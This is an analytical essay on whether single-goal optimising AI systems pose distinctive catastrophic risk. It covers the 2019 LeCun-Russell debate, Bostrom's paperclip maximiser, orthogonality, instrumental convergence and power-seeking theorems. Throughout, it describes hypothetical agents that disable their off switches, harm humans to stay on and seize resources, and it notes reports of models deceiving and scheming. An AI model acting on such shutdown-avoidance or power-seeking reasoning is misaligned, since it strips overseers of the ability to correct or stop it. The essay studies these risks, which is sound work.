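# Whether single-minded optimising systems pose a distinctive catastrophic risk

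## The question and the two opposite answers to it

An optimising system chooses actions or designs by how well they score on some measure, called its objective. A common example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch a cup of coffee. If the robot meets somebody who might switch it off, it has a reason to stop them, because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off. This is true even though its builders gave it no fear of death or dislike of people. Some researchers argue that the same reasoning in a far more capable machine could lead to the death or subjugation of most of humanity, and that a machine with one goal and nothing to hold it back is dangerous in a way that people and animals are not. Others reply that machines never evolved a will to live or to rule, so they have no reason to seize anything.

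Both answers use a few terms that need defining. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a dog or the coffee robot. A drive is a motive that an agent has for its own sake, such as hunger, fear or attachment. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else, as a traveller wants a train ticket. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) contrasts instrumental goals with final goals, which are what an agent ultimately aims at. For the coffee robot, getting coffee is the final goal and staying switched on is an instrumental one. The paper names four instrumental goals that recur in the literature: staying in existence, acquiring resources, becoming better at thinking, and protecting one's goals from change. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents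 with very different final goals all have reason to pursue goals like these.

"Catastrophe" also needs a definition, because writers on both sides use it loosely. Swoboda and colleagues point to an article in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and they propose to keep "existential" for human extinction. A broader definition of catastrophe, as the death or permanent disempowerment of a large part of humanity, suits the question of single-minded machines. It includes an outcome in which everyone survives but nobody can ever again overrule the machine.

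### The exchange of 2019

Supporters of the two answers debated in public in the autumn of 2019. On 26 September, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks and then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American.

LeCun and Zador begin their case with evolution. Natural selection produced intelligence because intelligence helped animals survive and breed, and it built the survival instinct into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people tend to conflate intelligence with the wish to dominate. LeCun and Zador point to other intelligent animals as counterexamples. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females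 do not seek dominance, though males of both species fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the wish to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. LeCun and Zador did see risks in AI, including autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and thought that talk of a robot takeover distracted from these.

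LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the long argument that followed is preserved in a transcript titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that the worried researchers had never relied on AI having a drive to dominate. Olds wrote that a capable AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then modelled the coffee robot as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that takes a series of actions and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. There is some chance that a human will switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best plan in this model includes pressing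 the button, however small the chance that the human will interfere.

The quarrel was not new. LeCun had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation, and Russell had told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false". LeCun now answered that he understood the argument and thought it mattered only in a fantasy world. He gave five reasons:

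1. The robot's interest in its own survival ends with the task. Once the coffee has arrived, anyone can turn the robot off.
2. Only very stupid designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, meaning extra parts of the objective that count against harmful behaviour.
3. Competent designers would also keep some way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour turned up, much as education and laws reshape what people aim at.
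4. Physics limits even the cleverest machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus, LeCun remarked, is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, designed solely to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Most of these objections concern what engineers would build and what they could do if they got it wrong, and none disputes Russell's calculation. LeCun compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. His one claim about motives was that instrumental goals affect behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. The orangutan is an awkward example, though, because it has plenty of hardwired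 drives for an instrumental goal to compete with, and the coffee robot has none.

Zador more directly questioned the calculation that killing the human is the best plan. Killing people, Zador argued, invites retaliation, and people could build protector robots to prevent it. A robot powerful enough to ignore these threats would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, offers 642 and −638, which is a solution but hardly the natural one.

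Russell answered that the plan is optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that the model was meant to show that dangerous behaviour can arise without emotion. He added that a robot which stops anyone from ever switching it off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. This second reply partly weakens Zador's objection, because the force field spares the human's life but leaves the human with no say over the machine, so the fear of permanent disempowerment remains. Zador's point about retaliation stands, but it protects people only for as long as they are strong enough to retaliate.

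Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, then asked why people would make machines that do not share their values. Russell said that they do it all the time. AI textbooks assume that the objective is fixed and known, and companies had built systems on that basis to maximise clicks on social media. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He saw this as the routine correction of an ordinary mistake. Russell thought it proved his point, because a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

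Both readings fit the facts, because Facebook got the objective wrong and was able to change it. The episode doesn't show what happens when a system has a reason to resist the change and is capable enough to do so, which is the case that worries Russell.

In 2019 LeCun also found reassurance in the fact that, as he put it, essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance, he said, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. This argument is weaker now. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay otherwise very sceptical of takeover stories, describes "agentic" AI systems that carry out multistep plans by acting on their digital surroundings. Whether such systems pursue any objective single-mindedly is a separate question.

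Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, tried to identify where the two sides disagree. In his account, LeCun and Zador say it would be stupid to build in an instinct for dominance, and Russell answers that danger can come from a slightly wrong objective and the instrumental goals that serve it. LeCun and Zador say that designers would add rules to protect people. Russell doubts that the rules could ever be complete, and thinks a powerful enough system could exploit any remaining gap, as powerful corporations do when they act legally but immorally. LeCun and Zador also propose defensive robots. Bengio inferred from Russell's remarks that these robots might have wrong objectives too, and would be armed.

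Bengio wrote that everything therefore came down to whether people can handle value misalignment, the mismatch between what a machine aims at and what people want. He was not sure that they can, but thought it reasonable to hope that they will. He suspected that the two sides differed partly in their tolerance for risk, with LeCun and Zador satisfied by a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell unwilling to accept the remaining 0.1% when the stakes were existential. He also worried that, even if good safeguards exist, one greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous system without them, a risk neither side had discussed much.

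LeCun described the disagreement much as Bengio did. He thought everyone might agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision. They differed over the risk of accidentally producing a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. By then they were hardly discussing the survival instinct, the subject of the original article.

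### The paperclip maximiser

Unlike fetching coffee, the task in the best-known example of a single-minded system has no end. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has this goal because well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing it, and it would do everything it could to resist any attempt to change the goal. The machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. People come to harm because they and everything they need are in the way of the factories.

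Bostrom contrasts this machine with the human mind and its "complicated evolved mental ecology of state-dependent competing drives, desires, plans, and ideals". A person may have no top goal, while a superintelligence might have a clearly identified one. It would then have good reason to keep that goal, because replacing it would make it less likely to be achieved.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also drew hope from single-mindedness, a point that people who know only the paperclip example tend to miss. A machine whose top goal was friendliness to people would hold on to that goal as firmly as a paperclip maximiser would hold on to its own, and he gave this as a good reason to build superintelligence with an explicit top goal. In his account, then, whether single-mindedness is a danger or a safeguard depends on the goal.

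### The dispute in 2026

People still give the same two answers, often using the same example of a cup of coffee. Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that this argument is very old and rests on a wrong assumption about how intelligence works. She said that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world. Mitchell is plainly right about people, but Bostrom would agree with her, since he thinks that people differ from the paperclip machine in just this respect.

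The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a more technical case for the reassuring answer in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), an essay that Human Progress also published. A chess program "wants" to win in some loose sense, but it does not resist when someone unplugs it one move before checkmate, because its goal does not reach beyond the game. Boudry thinks designers should give all AI systems bounded goals like this, which apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. LeCun, who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is also unworried. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he predicts that AI systems may outdo people at solving individual scientific problems and that people "will still be their boss".

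Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects both extremes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He disagrees that trained systems cannot go wrong, because developers have already seen them deceive, scheme and cheat. He also disagrees that training must produce systems that seek power. He argues that this pessimistic case rests on an unstated assumption that the machine is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas actual models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

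Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that pessimists do not assume this. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence wanting paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would produce exactly the same results as one wanting only paperclips. Writers use one goal because it makes the reasoning easier to follow. If he is right, "single-minded" is a slightly misleading name for the danger, because a machine with many goals could be just as bad.

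### Three meanings of "distinctive"

Much of this misunderstanding arises because "distinctive" is ambiguous. Calling the risk from single-minded systems distinctive can mean that the harm has a different cause, that it is more likely, or that it has no natural stopping point. The arguments for and against single-minded machines support some of these claims better than others.

The claim about cause is the most modest. The coffee robot has none of the usual human motives for killing, such as hatred, greed or fear. Its reason for disabling the human comes entirely from a harmless errand. A single sound example is enough to show that harm can arise this way, and Russell offered his model as one. If the example is sound, leaving aggressive drives out of a machine does not by itself make it safe. The model cannot show how often such harm would occur in practice.

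Likelihood is harder to establish. One would have to show that a single-minded system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than an equally capable agent with mixed motives. The agents must be equally capable because any agent that outthinks all of humanity might be dangerous, whatever its temperament. Amodei's worries include AI models that develop paranoid or violent personalities in training, which is a different danger from the single-minded pursuit of a goal such as making paperclips. One would also need evidence about how often designers get objectives wrong, whether they notice in time, and whether their safeguards hold.

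Human conquerors eventually stop because they get tired, grow old, lose interest or decide that they have enough. A machine with the goal "as many paperclips as possible" would have no such stopping point, and could always use another tonne of steel. But the goal "one cup of coffee, then wait for instructions" does seem to have one, which is why LeCun put the finished errand first on his list and why Boudry wants every goal to come with a limit. Whether a real machine's harm would continue without end depends on which of these two goals its own resembles.

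## What "purely optimising" means

The simplest definition of a single-minded machine is a machine with one goal. Yudkowsky's remark about paperclips and staples casts doubt on this definition, and so does a more general mathematical point, that anyone who knows what an agent prefers can usually rewrite its many goals as one.

### Why counting goals fails

Decision theorists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. If an act could turn out in several ways, they average the numbers, weighting each by its probability, and call the result the act's expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences among gambles obey a few consistency rules behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some utility function.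 Under one of these rules, transitivity, an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water.

The theorem puts no limit on what the agent may care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that utility can include pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health. It need not be selfish either, since someone may prefer to die rather than let a child die. A parent who consistently trades off children, work and sleep therefore "maximises one thing" just as the paperclip machine does.

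Even a system with no goals in the ordinary sense can count as a maximiser. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, and *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the example of a creature that only twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact series of twitches the creature makes and 0 to everything else, the creature maximises it perfectly. AI Impacts answers that pressure to be consistent could still make purposeful behaviour more likely, even if it rules nothing out. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about which systems will appear, and the phrase "maximises a utility function" is still too weak to distinguish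 the dangerous ones.

Some agents break the consistency rules, and people often do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man wired to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting gives a shock imperceptibly stronger than the last, he can never turn the dial back, and he earns $10,000 for every step up. Every step looks worth taking, yet the last setting is agony, and he would rather be back at zero with no money. His preferences are circular, so no utility function fits them. The encyclopedia also reports the more basic objection that an agent we can describe with a utility function need not contain one. A useful definition of purity has to cover both the shape of the objective and how the agent actually reaches its choices.

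### Dividing 100 units

A small calculation shows how much the shape matters. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between paperclips, p, and everything else, e. Its utility function is

U = p + 0.9e

This agent gives its two goals nearly equal weight, but it puts all its resources into paperclips. Each unit it moves from everything else to paperclips loses 0.9 and gains 1, however many units it has already moved. An even split scores 95, while a hundred paperclips score 100. The agent would make the same choice if the weight on everything else were 0.999. It therefore behaves like an agent that wants only paperclips, unless a unit of resources could produce more than about 1.11 units of everything else, in which case it would make no paperclips at all.

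Now keep the weights and change the shape:

U = ln p + 0.9 ln e

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra paperclip adds less to the score than the last. One more unit of paperclips adds about 1/p, and one more unit of everything else adds about 0.9/e. The score is highest when these are equal, so e = 0.9p. Since p and e must add up to 100, p is 100/1.9, or about 53, and e is about 47. Diminishing returns alone have turned a lopsided division into a nearly even one. Daniel Bernoulli used the same idea in 1738 to explain why a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not.

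The second agent balances its goals, but it does not moderate its pursuit of them. Its score rises by about 1.3 each time it doubles its resources, whether from 100 units to 200 or from a million to two million, so it always gains by acquiring more. It also balances only the things that appear in its function. If e stood for staples, people would gain nothing from the even split.

### Six marks of purity

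At least six features might make an optimising system "pure":

- It never satiates, so more of what it wants is always better.
- Its returns do not diminish, so the millionth paperclip is worth as much as the first.
- Only outcomes count, whatever actions led to them.
- It has no time limit, and results matter however far off they are.
- No rule, such as "never lie", can veto the action with the best score.
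- It has no rival motive, such as fear or affection, competing for control.

| | Never satiates | Returns do not diminish | Only outcomes count | No time limit | No rule can veto | No rival motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Addict | No | No | Mostly | No | Sometimes | No |
| Fanatic | Yes | Often | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
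| Coffee robot | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Addicts are less single-minded than they seem from outside, because a dose ends the craving for a while and many of them also want to quit. A fanatic's cause has no point at which it is complete, and it may outlast the fanatic's life. But fanatics get tired and frightened, love their families, and often belong to movements that forbid certain acts.

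The thermostat, the chess engine and the coffee robot have identical rows, but only the robot would disable a person. They differ in how much of the world each can model and act on. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) describes a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also works the windows, to a system that funds research, influences culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A single goal is therefore harmless in a system that can only switch a boiler on and off.

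Not all six marks belong in a definition. Diminishing returns produce balance only when an agent values at least two things. An agent that cares only about ln p, where p is the number of paperclips, still prefers more paperclips to fewer and would still turn the Earth into them. It differs from an agent that cares only about p in being more cautious about gambles. Suppose each is offered either 100 paperclips for certain or a coin toss between 10 and 200. The agent that cares about p takes the toss, because it yields 105 on average. The agent that cares about ln p takes the certain 100, because it values the toss the same as about 45 certain paperclips.

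Scoring only by outcomes is better treated as a separate property from single-mindedness, since a person can be just as single-minded about never telling a lie. An objective that scores only outcomes is consequentialist, and most fears about single-minded machines concern objectives of this kind. A time limit restricts how far ahead an agent plans, but the agent can be just as single-minded within that limit.

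A pure optimiser is an agent whose every choice serves one objective that can never be fully satisfied and is not limited by rules or weighed against other motives. A machine that adds a hundred goals into one score qualifies if that score determines everything it does, and so does Bostrom's machine whose top goal is friendliness. The twitching creature does not qualify, because no score guides its twitches. The coffee robot resembles a pure optimiser until the coffee arrives, and Russell's argument applies to it in full until then.

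No physical machine can always find the best action, because the calculation is too large. Grace concludes that everything with goals, including people, only approximates a utility maximiser. The definition allows for this, since it concerns what an agent's choices serve and doesn't require them to be perfect.

### Whether a capable agent could be a pure optimiser

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a pure optimiser could also be extremely intelligent. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that calculates digits of pi for ever. He adds that simple goals like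 these would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values.

The thesis depends heavily on this definition of intelligence. Many people feel that a really intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, and Bostrom allows that a being that failed to see this might be irrational in some richer sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would therefore choose great suffering on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He may be unreasonable, but he could still be excellent at planning.

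*The Domain of Orthogonality* raises a harder objection, from ethics. It argues that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, a large share of the supposed combinations of goals and intelligence cannot exist. Bostrom had anticipated this objection, replying that a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. His reply works if that faculty is separate from general skill at prediction and planning, but nobody has shown whether it is.

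Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *Arguing Orthogonality, Published Form*. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent that could take almost any goal but would need unlimited computing power. Since nobody can build AIXI, Armstrong also argues that physically possible superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals. He thinks that people able to build a human-level AI could give it any of a very wide range of goals.

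All of this concerns what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the suitably modest lesson that great skill at reasoning does not guarantee that a trained system will care about human welfare. Not everyone would want to buy a pure optimiser, either. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and thinks the market may favour systems well short of full maximisation.

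### Whether a single goal makes a system less intelligent

A more radical objection is that a mind with one goal could never become very capable. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values are inseparable in anything that has to cope with the real world.

Heylighen's argument starts from the number of options an agent faces. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, lines of play. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and life outside chess has no fixed list of moves. An agent that tried to work through every consequence before acting would never act, which he calls the frame problem. Animals avoid it because they evolved values that direct their attention. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without having to reason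 about poison. Heylighen thinks that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, avoid the problem in a similar way, by learning from human writing what is relevant and acceptable.

Heylighen argues that if a developer forced such a system to judge everything by the number of paperclips, it would lose this filter. It would dismiss ideas with no obvious bearing on paperclips, and so become less creative and less adaptive, even at making paperclips. If it tried to remove every obstacle, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs, as well as the side effects of each remedy, such as rust when metal replaces wood. He concludes that no amount of intelligence could complete this task, and that stories of machine takeover are "astronomically implausible".

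Heylighen's own chess example counts against this conclusion. Chess programs face all those lines of play, aim only at winning, and have outplayed the best humans for many years. They examine a tiny fraction of the possibilities, using rules of thumb, such as the high value of a queen, to help decide which. These rules filter the options but are not competing goals. A program protects its queen because queens help win games, and sacrifices the queen when that wins sooner.

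Heylighen objects that rules of thumb tend to work only in the field they came from. He grants that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, which he calls well-structured problems. He doubts that it helps as much with open-ended matters such as markets, societies and the weather, where good information runs out and extra reasoning brings smaller and smaller gains. This is a sensible reason to doubt that any machine could foresee everything, but it applies just as much to machines and people with many motives, so it doesn't show that a single goal is a handicap.

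He also asks too much of the machine. Engineers build bridges that stand without listing everything that could damage them. A machine could likewise do enormous harm with an incomplete plan, provided that the plan was better than its opponents' plans.

Heylighen is more convincing when he says that an agent in an open world needs a broad sense of what matters, and that language models learned theirs from people. But an agent can know what people value without valuing it. A con artist understands what his victims love and fear, and uses that understanding to rob them. Heylighen is confident that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is so alien to the text it was trained on. That is a reasonable prediction about a system that continues text in plausible ways. But a pure optimiser trained on the same text would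 also know that people find the idea monstrous, and might use this knowledge only to keep the plan secret.

The claim that having one goal makes thinking rigid confuses a fixed final goal with fixed subgoals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to keep its final goal but routinely change its subgoals as it learns. An agent that wanted to make paperclips would study termites, the weather or human psychology if any of them affected paperclip production. It would lack curiosity for its own sake, which could be a disadvantage because nobody knows in advance which idle questions will turn out to be useful. But an agent that understood this could set aside time for exploring. It might be less efficient than a naturally curious mind, but that falls far short of the incapacity Heylighen's argument requires.

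One of Heylighen's arguments against single goals supports the people he is criticising. He warns that the harder designers push a system to maximise one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes instead of doing what its users want. Finding loopholes takes ingenuity, so a system that does this well is not too stupid to be dangerous.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks that in practice only two things could explain how an AI managed to found innovative companies or invent new sciences. Either it imitates skilled people, which he believes gives language models almost all their ability, or it has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. He argues that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people have already written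 down. Humans had nobody to imitate when they went from the Stone Age to a modern economy, and they got there by choosing actions for their results. Byrnes therefore expects any superintelligence to choose actions the same way, and to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

His example supports the first half of that prediction better than the second. The people who invented farming and physics chose actions for their results, but they also had friends, felt shame and got bored. Byrnes credits social instincts with keeping humans from being ruthless. Human history suggests that minds with many motives can go far beyond existing knowledge, and that doing so takes a search for results, but not that the search must serve one objective with nothing weighed against it. Chess programs show that a single goal is compatible with superhuman skill, at least in a closed world.

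## Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

Chess also supplied an early example of how a harmless goal could make a machine dangerous. At a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, a speaker on the ethics of military robots remarked that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro replied in his own talk that even chess robots could do harm. In his text of the talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he predicts that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on the same kind of design as it learns and improves itself. Some features of that design resemble human drives, and he finds some of these good and others disturbing.

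Omohundro's robot aims to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win any after someone dismantles it, and it could win more with more computing power, so it has reason to protect itself and to acquire computing power. In the later *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he calls such subgoals "drives" because a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". They are still instrumental, since the robot has no use for survival apart from chess. Boudry's chess program lacks these drives because its goal ends with the game, while the robot's goal covers every game it could ever play.

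### The argument in four premises

Bostrom turned Omohundro's point into a general thesis in 2012, and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he used it to argue that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. Some things, such as staying in existence and having more resources, make success more likely for a very wide range of final goals.
2. A capable agent will discover that these things would help it.
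3. It will therefore pursue them.
4. It will pursue them far enough to take power away from people permanently.

The second premise is the least open to doubt, because an agent that never noticed the value of survival would hardly count as intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

The "therefore" in the third premise is more doubtful. Bostrom's definition goes directly from the claim that certain things would help most agents to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosophers David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), and J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separate these claims because a thing can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it.

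The alarming conclusion depends on the fourth premise. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats. People might be a threat, and their bodies are certainly physical resources the machine could use. Gallow notes that Bostrom claimed to see only the outlines of an argument that catastrophe is the default outcome.

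### What the coffee robot gains by disabling its switch

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a modest version of the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and repeats Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some arithmetic shows how strong a reason this gives a coffee-fetching robot to avoid being shut down.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

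0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

If it disables the switch first, it is certain to succeed and expects 1.00. A robot with no other concern therefore disables the switch.

The gain is tiny, though, so a small drawback can outweigh it. If reaching for the switch carried a 2% chance of spilling the coffee, the robot's expected score would fall to 0.98, and it would leave the switch alone.

A longer task gives the robot a much stronger reason to remove its off switch. If it must bring one cup every morning for ten years, and each morning there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers, it can expect to deliver about 99 cups. Without the switch, it would deliver about 3,650. The robot would therefore give up as much as 97% of its output to remove the switch, whereas the robot with a single errand would give up only 1%. LeCun's point that the danger ends with the task is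 a good one for short errands, but it weakens as the task gets longer.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Someone who doubts the coffee example can counter it with an imagined machine whose only goal is to be switched off. A few examples on either side cannot settle what most goals would favour, so Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to count how many goals favour seeking power. They cite LeCun and Zador's article among the sources that attribute the worry about power-seeking machines to a habit of picturing machines as people.

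Turner and colleagues use the same kind of model as Russell, a Markov decision process. The agent moves between states of the world, and a reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy maximises the reward the agent collects. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and study how the optimal policy changes with the reward function.

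For example, an agent might stand between two doors, one leading to shutdown and the other to a corridor with three rooms, any of which it can settle in forever. The agent looks so far ahead that only the place where it ends up matters. Each of the four end states is given a random reward from the same range. All four are equally likely to get the highest reward, so the agent chooses shutdown one time in four and the corridor the other three. If the corridor had 999 rooms, shutdown would be best one time in a thousand.

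The agent in this example has no dislike of shutdown. It usually avoids shutdown only because the corridor leads to more places.

The theorem does not need random draws. Four rewards, say 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other eighteen. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with a room's makes that room best, so the assignments that favour shutdown can never outnumber the rest. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they mean most rearrangements of any given reward function.

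One measure of a position's power is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose rewards are drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state can get only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent in a corridor with two rooms can choose the room with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, and a third room raises the average to 3/4. By this measure, an agent that avoids shutdown is also seeking power.

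The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other situations. A far-sighted player therefore does best to avoid immediate death under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the usual score.

Several assumptions lie behind this result:

- The agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues grant that even superhuman trained systems rarely do. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter.
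- The environment has a symmetry. The part of it that the agent can reach by staying on must contain a copy of what it can reach by shutting down. A single shutdown state makes this easy to satisfy, but irregular chance events can break the symmetry elsewhere.
- There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent is patient. If it looked only one step ahead, and all rewards came from the same random draw, it would choose either door equally often.

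Inferring from a result about "most reward functions" that a real machine will probably seek power requires assuming that the machine's rewards are as good as random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose rewards at random, but add that it may be hard to write a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Reward is also the agent's goal in the model, whereas a real system whose behaviour is shaped by rewards in training may come to aim at something else.

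### Whether power helps with most goals

Gallow suspects that the first premise is either trivial or false, depending on what "power" means. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful. But free birthday candles are useful in the same way, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to stockpile them, so this kind of usefulness doesn't show that machines would seek power. If power means having more options, it can be a disadvantage, because more options take longer to consider and an agent's neighbours may resent it for having more than they do. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

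Tarsney gives the premise a precise form that avoids some of these problems. He treats each plan open to an agent as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He assumes we know only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others and maximises expected utility. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

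Survival fits this definition fairly well. A living agent can do nothing and let events unfold as they would have without it, so it has the one lottery it would have if dead, plus many others. Information fits too, because an agent can ignore whatever it learns. Tarsney admits that both cases are somewhat idealised. Real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others, and his definition may not rank such choices.

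He also proves that no better definition can fill every gap. Suppose four outcomes are possible and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. A shield lets the agent remove any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please scores the worst outcome 0 and the other three 1. An agent that is hard to please scores the best outcome 1 and the other three 0.

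| | Expected score with the shield | Expected score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is content with every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that is satisfied by only one outcome wants help reaching it. Nobody can predict which kind of power an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals. The first premise therefore holds for survival and all-purpose resources like money, but it can't be used to predict many choices that involve trading one kind of power for another.

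### Whether an agent pursues whatever would help it

Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him, but he isn't trying to get it because he values the money less than the time it would take. Similarly, a machine asked to bring a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible could hoard resources or redesign its own mind first, but doing so would delay the milk.

People sometimes reply that acquiring resources would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that it would take them anyway. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the agent's desires. He goes a little too far, because a superintelligence's skill would shorten the work of acquiring resources and lower the risk of failure, and delay and failure set back most goals that anyone would think of giving a machine.

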